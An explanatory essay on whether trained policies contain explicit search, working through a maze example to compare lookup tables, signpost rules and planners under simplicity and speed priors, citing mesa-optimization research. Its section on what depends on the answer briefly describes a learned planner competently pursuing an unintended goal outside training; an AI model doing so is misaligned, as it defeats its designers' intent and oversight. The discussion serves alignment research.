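# Simplicity priors, speed priors and whether learned policies contain explicit search

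## What does it mean for a learned policy to contain search?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In most current AI systems, a training process finds the policy by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Two networks trained this way can behave alike but work differently inside. One may compare options each time it acts, as a chess program examines possible continuations before it moves, while the other may apply rules learned during training without comparing options.

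Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce networks that search or networks that apply ready-made rules. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) shaped much of the current debate. It suggested that a preference for short programs (a simplicity prior) would favour networks that search, while a preference for fast programs (a speed prior) would favour networks that apply ready-made rules. Testing this suggestion requires some agreement on what counts as search, and researchers disagree about that too.

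### One maze, three programs

A robot stands in a maze on a 16 by 16 grid of squares. The maze has no loops, so only one route joins any two squares. At every step, a program receives the robot's position and a target square, and outputs a move up, down, left or right. All programs that follow the route to the target therefore output the same moves.

The most direct such program is a stored table. It has a row for every pair of position and target, 65,280 rows in all, and each row holds one move. The program finds the row for the given pair, outputs the move and stops.

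A much smaller program keeps a map of the walls and recomputes the route at each step. It repeatedly extends every open path from the robot's square by one square, dropping paths that run into dead ends. When a path reaches the target, the program outputs that path's first move. The map is a world model, meaning stored information that predicts what follows from an action in a given state (for example, that a step left from this square reaches the next square, while a step up hits a wall). The target square is the goal. The planner is the routine that turns the map and goal into a route. It is separate from both because the same routine would run on another map or with another target.

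Suppose someone surveys the maze beforehand and puts up signposts. The surveyor starts in a corner, follows each passage to its end before trying the next, and numbers the squares in the order they are first visited. All the squares beyond a given opening then have consecutive numbers, so the signposts can be short. For example, a signpost might show that squares 40 to 97 are through the left opening, 98 to 130 are straight ahead, and all others are back the way you came. A program with these signposts chooses each move by checking a few ranges, without laying out any routes.

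The signposts are an orderly example of amortized heuristics, rules that training computes and stores so that the system needs little or no comparison of options at run time. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* explains that the word "amortized" comes from statistics. It describes doing a large computation once, to learn a mapping from problems to solutions, and spreading that effort over many later answers that each take little computation. In a neural network, each of these answers takes a single forward pass, one run from input to output. Heuristics inside a real network would presumably be messier than the signposts and sometimes wrong.

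The three programs have the same input-output behavior, so they are the same policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from a task and the history of observations and actions to probabilities over actions, without specifying how those probabilities are computed. The term "world model" is less settled. Zhu notes that people use it for video generators, simulators and predictive models of dynamics, and that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

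We can recover the whole map from the stored table, even though the program holds no map and no planner. For each pair of adjacent squares, we can look up the move from one to the other. There is a wall between them unless that move is a step straight across. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar but more general result. In fully observed environments, the policy of any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must encode the information needed to simulate the environment. Being able to recover a world model from a policy is therefore not evidence that the policy contains a planner.

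*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets a stricter test. The network's computation must pass through an internal representation of the state of the world that isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose simplified position on a floor plan determines its motion. But a fixed rule for each position could determine the motion, so a network could pass this test too without comparing any plans.

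Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system searches depends on the algorithm it runs, so behaviour cannot settle the question. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very effectively, but the cap's designer did the search that produced this result.

### Two meanings of the word

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. A process is more search-like if it evaluates more candidates.

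This narrow sense matches what Abram Demski calls selection in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try any option in some space and get feedback on how good each one is, and only its final output matters. Demski contrasts this with control, as in a heat-seeking missile, which flies one path and cannot go back to try another, so every correction matters. The missile may even have an explicit aim and a simple world model for tracking its target, and still steer by formula without comparing alternatives.

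Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it gets only one attempt at each game, but it chooses each move by selecting among many possible continuations. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one. The maze program with the planner also has this structure, because the robot walks one path through the real maze while the planner tries many on the map. Demski describes selection and control as clusters with no formal boundary between them, and ends by wondering whether they are two kinds of system or two ways to analyse the same system.

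In the comments on Vendrov's post, John Wentworth rejected the emphasis on candidates. Wentworth defined a general search process as anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing actions and checking their consequences is one way to do this, but a very inefficient one. Better methods store the answers to subproblems, or drop some of a problem's constraints to get a rough guide to the full solution. Wentworth observed that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on particular solutions.

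Four standard procedures show where the two senses differ. A*, a route-finding algorithm, scores each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance, and extends the route with the lowest total first. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in which the objective improves fastest and takes a small step that way. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by adding multiples of one equation to another until each unknown is isolated. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off.

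| Procedure | Narrow sense (Vendrov): evaluates many candidates | Broad sense (Wentworth): takes any problem from a wide class, returns a plan |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes, a central example | Yes: any map, start and target |
| Gradient descent | Yes, a central example, though a run of a few steps hardly counts | Yes: a very broad class of objectives |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No: it computes the answer directly | Yes on Vendrov's reading; doubtful if linear equations are too narrow a class |
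| Thermostat | No, a central counterexample | No: it handles one fixed kind of problem |

The disagreement over whether Gauss-Jordan elimination counts as search is only about the word. Everyone agrees on what each step does, and the label doesn't affect the procedure's speed or reliability. The same is true of human problem-solving. Vendrov calls it "not very search-like" because people weigh perhaps a few dozen possibilities, while Wentworth treats it as a model case of search, but they describe what people do in nearly the same way. Vendrov eventually proposed saying "selection" to avoid confusion.

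A commenter raised a more awkward objection, that the broad definition seems to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it leaves out methods specific to a small number of problems. This answer works reasonably well in the maze. The table covers 65,280 questions, all about one maze. If a wall moves, some of the rows become wrong and the program cannot repair them, whereas the planner needs only a corrected map. Vendrov and Wentworth also disagree about whether training would ever produce a routine this general that the network has enough compute to run, and agreeing on a definition would not settle that.

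Two further definitions are close to the narrow sense. Hubinger and colleagues require that the system look through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective, and that it represent this objective explicitly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted a definition they could check inside a network with no built-in world model. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and acts under their influence. These definitions share the core of explicit search, which is a process at run time that generates or compares several candidate actions or plans and returns one that scores well. The maze planner does this, but the table and the signposts do not. An explicit search may handle a wide or narrow range of problems.

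### Search by degrees

Real programs can fall between the planner and the signposts. A* moves gradually from one to the other as its estimate of the remaining distance improves. With no estimate, it explores the maze evenly in all directions, as the planner does. With straight-line distance as the estimate, it favours squares nearer the target and usually explores fewer. With a table of exact distances, it never extends a wrong path, and nearly all the work is done before run time, in preparing the table. Vendrov observes more generally that an infinitely efficient search never considers a suboptimal action and is just optimal control.

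Game-playing systems deliberately combine learned networks with search. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one trained network suggests moves worth examining and another estimates who is winning, so the tree search starts from good candidates and can stop early. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* describes this combination as usual among systems that search, and reports evidence from cognitive science that people also combine the two, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. Vendrov was unsure how to classify the policy network of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, when it runs without its tree search. It probably doesn't compare options, but it was trained to imitate the results of a search.

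Counting the plans a network compares can also mislead. One of Wentworth's critics pointed out that a network might compare ten plans, or a million, but do most of the useful work in producing those plans rather than others. *Searching for Search* (2022) measures this work in bits. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimization, and one can ask where each bit came from. Chess masters, for example, remember positions in chunks, which are groups of pieces stored as single units, and their advantage in recall over weaker players vanishes when the pieces are placed randomly. Their concepts have ruled out most of the possible arrangements before they compare any moves.

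The essay *searching for searching for search* (2024) notes that even a thermostat can be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down". It develops a definition of search meant to cover all reasonable examples, but concludes that this definition is too broad to tell anyone what to look for in a network. It suggests looking for smaller parts, such as a step that scores options or one that eliminates them. Sensible questions about a trained network are then how many candidates it compares, what kind they are, and how much of its success depends on comparing them.

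### What depends on the answer

People worry about learned search mainly because a policy that searches for ways to reach a goal may keep pursuing that goal competently in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the objects. A policy made of amortized heuristics has to rely on its old rules generalizing to the new case. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* predicts that such a policy will stay fairly close to its past behaviour, while a planner with enough computing time can depart from it arbitrarily far.

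Explicit search could also help with alignment. If a network contains a general search routine that takes the goal as a separate input, engineers who could find that input could change it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed locating the network's internal concept for what its designers want, locating the search, and aiming the search at that concept. Commenters doubted that the parts could be separated so cleanly. One gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search relies on specialized knowledge about winning. If its goal were instead to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, its stored endgame results would become useless. Wentworth thinks good heuristics depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps with any target in a maze.

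The signposts in the maze support Wentworth on that point, but they also weaken the link between search and control over the goal. They are specific to one maze but work for every target in it, so anyone can redirect the robot by changing the target, even though the robot has no planner.

### Weighing programs by length and by time

Since the three programs agree on every input, no test of their answers could favour one over another. Something else has to, and a prior is a way to say what. A prior over programs is a set of weights, one for each possible program, that is in place before any data arrive. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known one, in which a program of n bits gets weight 2^(−n). Each extra bit halves the weight. The formula has a simple reading: if a machine took its program from coin tosses, 2^(−n) is the chance that the tosses would spell out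 that particular program. (As long as no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one.)

Data then change the weights. By Bayes' rule,

weight of p after the data ∝ 2^(−length of p) × probability of the data according to p.

Suppose the data are correct moves for some pairs of position and target, and each wrong answer divides a program's weight by 1,024, or 2^10. A mistake then lowers the weight as much as ten extra bits of length. A program 50 bits longer than another has the higher weight if it makes at least six fewer mistakes. If two programs fit the data equally well, the shorter one has the higher weight.

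As a rough estimate for the maze, the full table needs two bits for each of its 65,280 moves, or 130,560 bits. The wall map needs 480 bits, one for each place where a wall could stand between two squares. If the path-finding routine takes 2,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, the program with the planner takes 2,480. The signposts take about 7,000. The simplicity prior therefore ranks the planner first, with a weight 2^128,080 times that of the table.

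That margin depends on how many cases the training data cover. If they cover only 100 pairs of position and target, a table of them takes 1,800 bits, at 18 bits a row, and is shorter than the planner. At 138 rows, the planner becomes shorter. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated enough, listing every turn takes more bits than a general method for solving mazes, so training on that one maze under strong pressure for short programs could produce a solver for every maze.

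A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The table, the planner and the signposts all compute the same function, so they share a single K, which is at most 2,480 bits under the assumptions above. A bias towards functions with low K therefore does not by itself favour the planner over the signposts. To do that, the bias has to act on the program inside the policy, not just on the function it computes. No algorithm can compute K for every function. K also depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant for any two general-purpose languages. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger told Daniel Filan that he guessed search is fairly easy to write in the "language" of network weights, but that he did not know.

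Description length doesn't depend on running time, so a simplicity prior gives two equally long programs the same weight even if one finishes in a millisecond and the other runs for billions of years. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and may well be the shortest sorting program.

A speed prior penalizes running time as well as length, so a program gets less weight the longer or slower it is. Versions differ in how steeply the weight falls. In the maze, the planner may have to visit up to 256 squares for each move, while the signposts need a few comparisons and the table needs a single lookup. Filan objected that finding one row in a huge table must be slow. Hubinger replied that standard ways of indexing a table make the expected lookup time roughly constant, whatever the table's size. Under a mild time penalty, the planner still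 has the most weight. As the penalty grows, the signposts come to have more weight than the planner, and eventually the table has more than either.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a 2019 post by Hubinger, calls biases towards simplicity and low running time the two most natural from a theoretical point of view. They are candidate descriptions of a neural network's inductive bias, not explicit instructions to the network. Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one solution out of the many that fit the data equally well.

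## How many bits does a planner cost beside a world model?

A preference for short programs might favour planners because planning compresses behaviour. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider tasks that need a complicated policy. They suppose that training favours learned algorithms of low complexity, so it will tend to find a compressed form of that policy. A search program is one such form, because it stores a method for working out what to do, which can be much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. If the program can also learn the important features of its surroundings while it runs, it needs less stored knowledge and can be shorter still.

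They expect this effect to be largest when the details of a task vary widely but one high-level method handles them all. Chess and Go have enormous numbers of positions, and tree search guided by heuristics works on all of them. A classifier trained on random noise, by contrast, has no pattern to compress.

The argument treats the searching program as a single item, but such a program has parts, and the parts can differ greatly in length. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

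K(policy) ≤ K(model) + K(goal) + K(planner) + c.

K(model) is the length of the shortest program that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. K(goal) is the length of the shortest program that recognises success. In a maze, that program contains little more than the target's coordinates, and the term drops out if the target is given as an input. K(planner) is the length of the shortest routine that turns any model and any goal into actions. The constant c, which does not depend on the world, covers the code that connects the three parts and marks where each ends.

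The inequality holds because the connected parts form one program for the policy, and the shortest program cannot be longer than that one. It gives only an upper bound. If the best policy in some complicated world is "always go left", K(policy) is a few bits, however many bits it takes to describe the world. The bound therefore shows that a planner is one compact way to write a policy down, but not whether a more compact way exists.

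### A maze of 10,000 squares

A larger version of the robot's maze, 100 squares by 100, illustrates the sizes of the terms. It is again drawn at random from all the loop-free mazes on its grid. *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, lists 4 such mazes on a 2 by 2 grid, 192 on a 3 by 3 grid and 557,568,000 on a 5 by 5 grid. On large grids each extra square multiplies the number by about 3.2, according to the growth rate in *Spanning tree generating functions and Mahler measures* (2012). That is 1.68 bits per square, or 16,800 bits for the whole maze. The exact figure is about 16,570, because squares at the border have fewer neighbours, but the round figure is close enough here. Most mazes have no description much shorter than this, because there are far fewer short descriptions than mazes.

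We assume the planner uses breadth-first search, which extends every open path one square at a time, and takes 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. This size is realistic, since the best entries for a maze task on code.golf, a site where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, take 108 bytes in C, 116 in Python and 195 in Rust.

The robot can do without the planner by storing either a single route or a table of next moves. A route of 2,000 steps needs at most about 3,200 bits, since a robot that never turns back has at most three choices at each step. At two bits a move, a table for one target takes 20,000 bits, and a table covering all targets takes 200 million.

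| Program | One target and start, maze stored | One target and start, maze visible in the input | Every target and start, maze stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 3,200 bits | 3,200 bits | Does not cover the task |
| Breadth-first search, with a map if needed | 18,400 bits | 1,600 bits | 18,400 bits |
| Table of next moves | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits | 200 million bits |

The single long maze in the 2019 paper therefore supports the argument only if the maze is visible in the input. The planner then needs no stored map and is shorter than any incompressible route of more than about 1,000 steps. If the program has to store the maze, the route is 15,200 bits shorter than the map and planner together, and the simplicity prior favours the route by a factor of 2^15,200. Hubinger and colleagues describe an algorithm that is given a maze and must output a path, which suggests that they mean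 a visible maze.

A very regular maze is an exception, because its map is short. *MIDTERM Is a Deterministic Technique to Exit Recursive Mazes* (2026) studies mazes with rooms that contain copies of the whole maze. The shortest path through such a maze can be exponentially longer than the maze's description. In that case, storing the description and a planner takes far fewer bits than listing the steps, even for one target. However, the search may have to visit exponentially many places.

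In the random maze, the map with the planner takes fewer bits than the stored routes once there are enough targets. Six separate routes of 2,000 steps each take 19,200 bits in total, already more than the map with the planner. The switch may need somewhat more targets than this calculation suggests, because routes from the same starting square overlap and a program needs to store the shared stretches only once. But with enough targets, the routes together cover every passage, and the program has in effect stored the maze.

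Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar result with a different kind of bit, one that measures how far an optimizer has narrowed down a set of options. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization in total, for an environment with N different instances that each need a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on building a learned search that contributes x bits whenever it runs, and spreads the rest over the instances. Each instance then receives

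(P − f(x))/N + x.

The search is worth building if x is greater than f(x)/N. If it takes 100,000 bits to build, for example, it must contribute more than 10,000 bits per run when there are ten instances, or more than 10 bits per run when there are 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that the number of bits needed to build a search hardly depends on the environment, and that the instances share no structure that a common heuristic could use.

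All these comparisons also assume that the robot is trained to take the direct route. If training rewards reaching the target by any route, a robot in a loop-free maze can keep the wall on the same side and follow it until it gets there. This rule works for every target without a map or a planner, and it is probably shorter than breadth-first search.

### Ten tasks, one map

Suppose programmers write a separate program for each of a system's ten tasks, each with its own map and planner. The programs total 184,000 bits. If all ten tasks concern the same maze, the programs can share one map, which saves nine copies, or 151,200 bits. Sharing one planner also saves nine copies, or 14,400 bits.

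The tasks determine which of these savings are available. Ten targets in one maze allow both, and the total falls to 18,400 bits. Tasks in ten different mazes can share a planner but not a map. If the tasks are ten kinds of question about one maze, such as how many dead ends it has or which square is farthest from the entrance, they can all use the map, but a route-finding planner helps with only some of them.

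In this example, sharing one world model saves about ten times as many bits as sharing one planner, so a preference for short programs favours the shared model much more strongly. The ratio would be larger in a richer world, where the model would be longer but breadth-first search would stay the same length. A shared model also shortens rules that don't involve planning. For example, the rule "at a junction, prefer the opening that leads towards the target" can read the openings from the map that the other tasks already use. The large saving from sharing a model is therefore a reason to expect world models in systems that do many things, but a much weaker reason to expect planners.

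### A proof about models

A policy that handles enough goals has to encode the model in some form. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent observes the state in full. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate.

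Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its actions can work out how the environment behaves. To estimate the probability P that a certain action in state s leads to state s′, they give the agent a goal with two alternatives: take the action in s a fixed number of times and reach s′ at most r times, or do the same and reach s′ more than r times. The agent's first move reveals which alternative it is pursuing. A good agent pursues "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r rises to near the typical number of successes. If there are 100 tries and the agent switches at about r = 30, P is about 30%.

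The error of the resulting estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, goals of up to 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 10%, this comes to about 0.07. If an outcome is certain, as every step in the maze is, P is 0 or 1 and the error is zero. The method also worked even when agents violated its assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the method's average error still shrank as they learned to handle longer goals.

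They also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them. The stored route is similarly limited, but for a different reason. It serves one goal and contains information only about the passages along the way.

The theorem adds a lower bound to the bit accounting. The extraction procedure is one fixed program that works for all such agents and environments, so running it on a policy gives a description of the model:

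K(model) ≤ K(policy) + K(extraction procedure) + c.

Where outcomes are uncertain, "model" here means the approximate model that the procedure recovers. The theorem does not cover the maze programs, because they accept only single targets. But a short loop that checks the move between each pair of neighbouring squares still recovers the map, as it did in the smaller maze. Any program that finds the way to every target therefore needs nearly 16,800 bits. The map with breadth-first search uses 18,400, so no program for this policy, with or without a planner, can be more than roughly 2,000 bits shorter.

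No such lower bound is known for the planner. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". A policy can meet the theorem's assumptions without a planner. For example, a table could list the best move for every goal of up to n subgoals, at every position and every stage of progress through the goal. It would meet every assumption while only looking up one entry at a time. It would also be far larger than the table of 200 million bits, which does not meet the assumptions because it accepts only single targets.

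Later extensions leave this gap open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they observe only in part. The optimal agent in the second proof does very little planning. It uses arithmetic to decide which of two alternatives is more likely to succeed, commits to that one with its first action, and then moves at random, which works because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

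*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a family of prediction tasks. Such an agent must have an approximate world model and, when it cannot observe everything, a memory that distinguishes histories that call for different predictions. For some families of tasks, Nayebi also derives a modular organization of this information. This result describes how the agent divides up what it represents and does not imply that it has a separate planning routine.

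However, the world model does not have to be part of the program. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that receives no label for its task or environment and observes only its own trajectory. Whatever it knows about its particular world must then be in its memory. One example is a robot that maps a new maze as it explores. The map's 16,800 bits come from experience, so the program needs only a way to draw maps and use them. The planner is then a large share of the program, as it is when the maze is visible in the input.

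### How much is 1,600 bits?

A simplicity prior gives a program with a planner far less weight than the same program without one, even though the planner makes up only about 9% of the 18,400 bits and would be a minute share of a program that also had to model a city. The prior compares programs by the ratio of their weights, and an extra 1,600 bits divide a program's weight by 2^1,600, a number with 482 digits, whether the rest of the program takes 16,800 bits or 16.8 billion. If each wrong answer divides a program's weight by 2^10, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a program without the planner loses its advantage once it makes 160 more mistakes than the program with it.

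The useful comparison is with the shortest alternative that fits the data equally well, and the result depends heavily on which alternative is used. The planner is almost 200 million bits shorter than the full table. But in a maze without loops, a more compact version of the signposts is also much shorter than the table.

One square is the root, and every other square holds an arrow pointing to the next square on the path to the root. At two bits an arrow, this takes about 20,000 bits, compared with 19,800 for a plain map with one bit for each place where a wall could stand. The arrows record every passage in the maze, so a good code compresses them to the same 16,800 bits as the map. To choose a move, the program follows the arrows from the target towards the root. If this chain passes through the robot's square, the robot steps to the square just before it in the chain. Otherwise, it follows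 the arrow on its own square.

This program finds the way to every target without comparing routes. Its rule fits in about 100 characters of Python, or 800 bits, and the program is about 800 bits shorter than the map with breadth-first search. Under these assumptions, the simplicity prior favours the program without search by a factor of 2^800.

The arrow program's lead isn't robust. A more compact planner would remove most of it, since the shortest Python entry for the maze task on code.golf takes 928 bits (a rough comparison, because the two tasks differ). The lead also depends on the maze having no loops. If several routes join the same two squares, one set of arrows records only one of them, so the program will sometimes take a detour, while breadth-first search still finds the shortest route. To match it, the arrow program might need a different set of arrows for many of the targets,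 which would bring it closer to the size of the full table. A world with many alternative routes therefore favours the planner much more strongly than a maze with only one route between any two squares.

The choice of programming language can also outweigh a lead of 800 bits. K differs between two languages by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs.

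Interpreters can be small. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a minimal programming language designed to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. *Most functional*, Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, includes an interpreter in this language for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands. The interpreter takes about 112 bytes, or 896 bits, so every Brainfuck program has an equivalent in Tromp's language that is at most roughly 900 bits longer. That is small compared with a map, but larger than the arrow program's lead over the planner. On code.golf, the shortest maze programs range from 43 to 566 bytes depending on the language, a spread of more than 4,000 bits for the same task. Someone could also design a language with breadth-first search as a built-in command, in which the planner would take almost no bits.

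A gap of 200 million bits is too large for any reasonable choice of language to erase, but a gap of a few hundred bits between two short general procedures could disappear in a different language. A gap that small therefore supports no firm prediction about which procedure a simplicity prior selects. For a neural network, the relevant "language" is whatever its architecture makes easy to express, and nobody has measured how many bits breadth-first search takes in that language compared with following arrows.

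### The same function, written differently

The table, the arrows and the map with breadth-first search have the same K, so a prior that assigns weight 2^(−K) to functions cannot distinguish between them. It can give different weights to functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

Suppose training covers half of the 100 million pairs of position and target. If the remaining 50 million moves are correct for the same maze, the complete function has a K of at most 18,400 bits. Specifying arbitrary moves instead typically takes about 100 million bits, so the prior strongly favours the correct ones. If training has a similar bias, the network should navigate between new pairs of squares as a planner would, whether or not it contains one. Good performance on new targets is then evidence that the network computes a simple function, but little evidence of how it does so.

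Even under a prior that penalises the length of the program as written, a short program may search only once. It could store the map and the planner, compute the whole table of moves when it starts up, and look up its moves from then on. This takes only slightly more bits than planning afresh at every step. Length distinguishes the two programs only if the measure counts the finished table, as a count of the bits in a network's trained weights would. Whether training favours low K, or short programs in any sense, is a separate question that needs evidence from networks.

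Simplicity also does not reliably show which goal a policy has, even if the policy really does consist of a planner and a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers pairs of a planner and a reward function that together reproduce a person's behaviour. If the planner in any such pair is changed to seek the lowest reward and every reward changes sign, the behaviour stays the same and the complexity stays about the same. The maze planner, for example, could instead score each route by its length with a minus sign and pick the highest score. Some degenerate pairs are also close to the shortest possible description, while the pair that people would recognise as reasonable is probably longer.

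### Would a useful planner still be short?

Breadth-first search is a poor planner for almost anything larger than a maze. With 30 possible actions at each step, there are about 600 trillion sequences of ten steps. A planner that used subproblems, abstractions and rules of thumb, as people do, would need code for each of them. Better search takes more code even in tiny programs. A very small maze solver on the website of the IOCCC, the contest that published Tromp's interpreter, uses breadth-first search. Its author admits that this is slow on some maps, but says that a version with A* came out too big.

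Some of the additional machinery is fairly general, such as a routine that drops constraints to get a rough estimate. In a maze, for instance, it could ignore the walls and count the squares between two points, which never overstates the true distance. One such routine could work for many problems, as long as the model lists its constraints separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a planner with such routines takes 160,000 bits (20 kilobytes), a hundred times as many as breadth-first search. It would still be small beside a detailed model of the world, and it would save bits once it replaced more than 50 separate routes of 3,200 bits each. A system that has to solve thousands of different problems would easily pass that point, but one with a narrow job might not.

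Other machinery is specific to one domain and may take many bits to specify. In AlphaGo, the trained networks contain far more information than the tree search that uses them. It's also unclear whether this information belongs to the model or the planner in the inequality, because a judgment about who is winning depends on the rules, the goal and how far the search can look ahead. A sum of separate terms therefore describes a system like AlphaGo much less well than it describes a textbook planner.

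Chess shows where the extra length comes from. The rules are a complete world model and fit in a few kilobytes at most. Checkmate is easy to define, and a routine that examines every continuation to the end of the game is about as short as breadth-first search. Together these make a very short program that plays perfect chess, but no computer could finish its calculation for the first move. Under a prior that ignores running time, this program outranks every practical chess engine that is longer. Abstractions and stored judgments justify their added length only when the program has to answer in a reasonable time.

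## How does a charge for running time change the comparison?

A speed prior takes running time into account when ranking programs. The name covers several rules, and their effects on search differ greatly. Some add one bit to a program's penalty each time its running time doubles, so even a search that takes billions of steps gets only a small penalty. Others add a fixed amount for every step, or exclude any program that takes too long, and these can rank a program that stores a huge table above a short program that searches.

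### One bit for each doubling

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, devised the best-known rule in the early 1970s, as Allender recounts in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*. Levin's measure, called Kt, scores a program by

length in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs).

The Kt of an output is the lowest score of any program that produces it. The logarithm goes up by one when the number of steps doubles, so making a program twice as slow raises its score as much as making it one bit longer. A thousand steps add about 10 bits to the score, a million add about 20 and a billion add about 30.

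This exchange rate matches what blind guessing can achieve. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the example of an n-bit answer that a program can find only by trying candidates. Trying them all takes about 2^n steps, and each bit of the answer known in advance halves the search. A program that guesses the first k bits at random and tries every way to complete them takes only 2^(n−k) steps, but its guess has a 1 in 2^k chance of being right, so the running time divided by the chance of success is still 2^n.

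The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber coined the term "speed prior" and set out the idea in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and *The Speed Prior* (2002). It starts from the postulate that all the outputs no method can compute within t steps should together have a probability at most proportional to 1/t (Schmidhuber, *The New AI*, 2003).

To turn this into a formula, imagine a computer that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps, so a program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the time. A program that needs t steps finishes in the phase whose number is its length plus log₂ t, rounded up, which is its Kt score. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the probability. Within a phase, each program gets weight 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff's prior. Length therefore counts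 twice, once through the phase and once through this weight. Up to a constant factor, an output's probability is

the sum of 2^(−2·length)/time over all programs that produce it.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that Schmidhuber's prior has this form and proposed a variant in which length counts once:

the sum of 2^(−length)/time.

The variant and Schmidhuber's prior can rank the same programs differently. Suppose one program is 6 bits longer than another but 512 (2^9) times as fast. Under the variant, the faster program loses 6 bits for its length and gains 9 for its speed, so it has eight times the weight of the slower one. Under Schmidhuber's prior, it loses 12 bits and gains 9, so it has an eighth of the weight.

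Both speed priors were meant for prediction. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, which no algorithm can compute, they can be computed to any accuracy, though Filan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time. They also proved that a predictor using their variant learns quickly if some program generates the sequence in polynomial time, with errors on the first n symbols growing no faster than log n.

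Logarithmic charges also appear in recent work on neural networks. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) measures how hard it is for a language model to produce a given text. The measure adds log₂ of the charge for the model's reasoning to −log₂ of the probability that the text then follows. If the charge is proportional to the number of tokens, going from 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 16,000 adds four bits, so it lowers the total only if it makes the text more than 16 times as likely. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies Levin's sum to image networks that run the same few blocks of layers repeatedly. The sum counts the description of each distinct block once and adds only the logarithm of the running time.

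### Timing the maze programs

In the maze of 10,000 squares, suppose breadth-first search takes ten steps per square, or 100,000 steps to choose a move. The arrow program follows a chain of up to 2,000 arrows, which takes up to 10,000 steps at five steps per arrow. With signposts like those in the small maze, the program compares a few numbers in about 100 steps, but storing the signposts would take about 450,000 bits because this maze needs more of them and their numbers are longer. Finding an entry in the full table takes about 30 steps, one for each bit of the entry's address. These step counts are illustrative and leave out any time needed to unpack a compressed maze.

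| Program | Length in bits | Steps per move | Kt score | Score at 1 bit per step | Score at 100 bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map with breadth-first search | 18,400 | 100,000 | 18,417 | 118,400 | 10,018,400 |
| Arrows | 17,600 | 10,000 | 17,613 | 27,600 | 1,017,600 |
| Signposts | 450,000 | 100 | 450,007 | 450,100 | 460,000 |
| Full table | 200,000,000 | 30 | 200,000,005 | 200,000,030 | 200,003,000 |

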